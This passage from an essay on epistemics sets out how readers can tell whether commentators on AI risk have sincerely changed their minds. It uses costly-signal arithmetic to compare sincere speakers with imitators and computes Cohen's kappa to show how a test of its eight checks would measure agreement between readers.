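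A novice who gets stuck can ask experts whether one claim supports another, rather than whether AI is dangerous, which they disagree about. Pell and Garrick disagree about nearly everything, but both would probably say that controlling AI matters more to her case than translators do. If well-informed people on both sides say a claim was central, it probably was. If each side says whatever suits it, as happened over Yudkowsky's old writings, the reader should leave the question open and rely on the checks that need less knowledge.

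### Commentators who learn the signs

Suppose Voss reads a list like this one. She publishes a post called "What I got wrong", quotes her 2023 promise word for word, names the assumption behind it and thanks her critics. A month later her salespeople are making the same promise with a new date. She gave up nothing by writing most of the post, and it would still impress many readers.

A sign is worth trusting if it costs an imitator more than it costs someone sincere. Say Voss gains 10 units of reputation by seeming to have changed her mind, and readers expect her to add a dated prediction that fits her new view. She loses 30 if it fails. Someone who has thought the matter through gets such predictions right 70 per cent of the time, and someone copying the form gets them right 40 per cent of the time. On average they gain:

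sincere: 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1

imitator: 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −8

Only the sincere person has a reason to make the prediction, so it is a good sign. But now suppose that only a third of readers ever go back to see what happened, so a failure costs 10 on average:

sincere: 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7

imitator: 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4

Sincere speakers and imitators now both gain from making a prediction, so it no longer helps a reader tell them apart. An imitator can also predict something that everyone already considers 95 per cent likely. For the check to work, the speaker has to predict something that their old view made unlikely, and someone has to keep a record of the prediction.

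The hardest sign to fake is a changed recommendation that affects the speaker's own money or work. Karnofsky's grants were one example, and Voss could supply another by offering refunds to customers who bought because of her promise. An early concession is also hard to fake, because the speaker's friends may still hold the old view, and nobody can make one after most people have changed their minds. A correction at the top of a popular old article is easy to write but uncomfortable to leave up, since every new reader sees it. Tone, a list of past mistakes and praise for one's critics are all easy to fake.

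Judging a concession by what the person gave up to make it can be unfair to people with little to lose. A student who changes her mind has no grants to redirect and no famous article to correct, so readers learn very little about her from the absence of such steps. They learn more when a chief executive apologizes without taking any.

### Would two readers agree?

No one has tested these eight checks as a set, so we don't know how well novices would do with them. Anderson supported her claim that laypeople can apply her criteria by searching for "global warming" herself and following links from Wikipedia. She limited herself to the first few results and the prominent links on those pages. She showed that the information was easy to find, but a professional philosopher isn't a typical reader, and she didn't test anyone else.

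Readers may also disagree about how much a concession matters. The online workers in Musi and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a sentence contained a concession at all, which ought to be easier to judge. Wiblin's case suggests that some of the disagreement would come from readers having different conclusions in mind. One reader could call his concession load-bearing, thinking of his dates, while another called it peripheral, thinking of his warning. It would help if readers wrote down which conclusion they mean before they start.

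A test of the checks would need to allow for lucky agreement. Suppose two readers sort the same 100 concessions, and each decides that 20 are load-bearing. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 of the 100, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. If they in fact agreed on 76, that would sound respectable. But a standard measure called Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most there could have been:

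(76 − 68) / (100 − 68) = 0.25

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each reader would call 20 concessions load-bearing, but they would agree on only 8 of them. Researchers could test whether looking up the old article helps by giving half of the readers both the article and the admission, giving the rest only the admission, and comparing the two groups.
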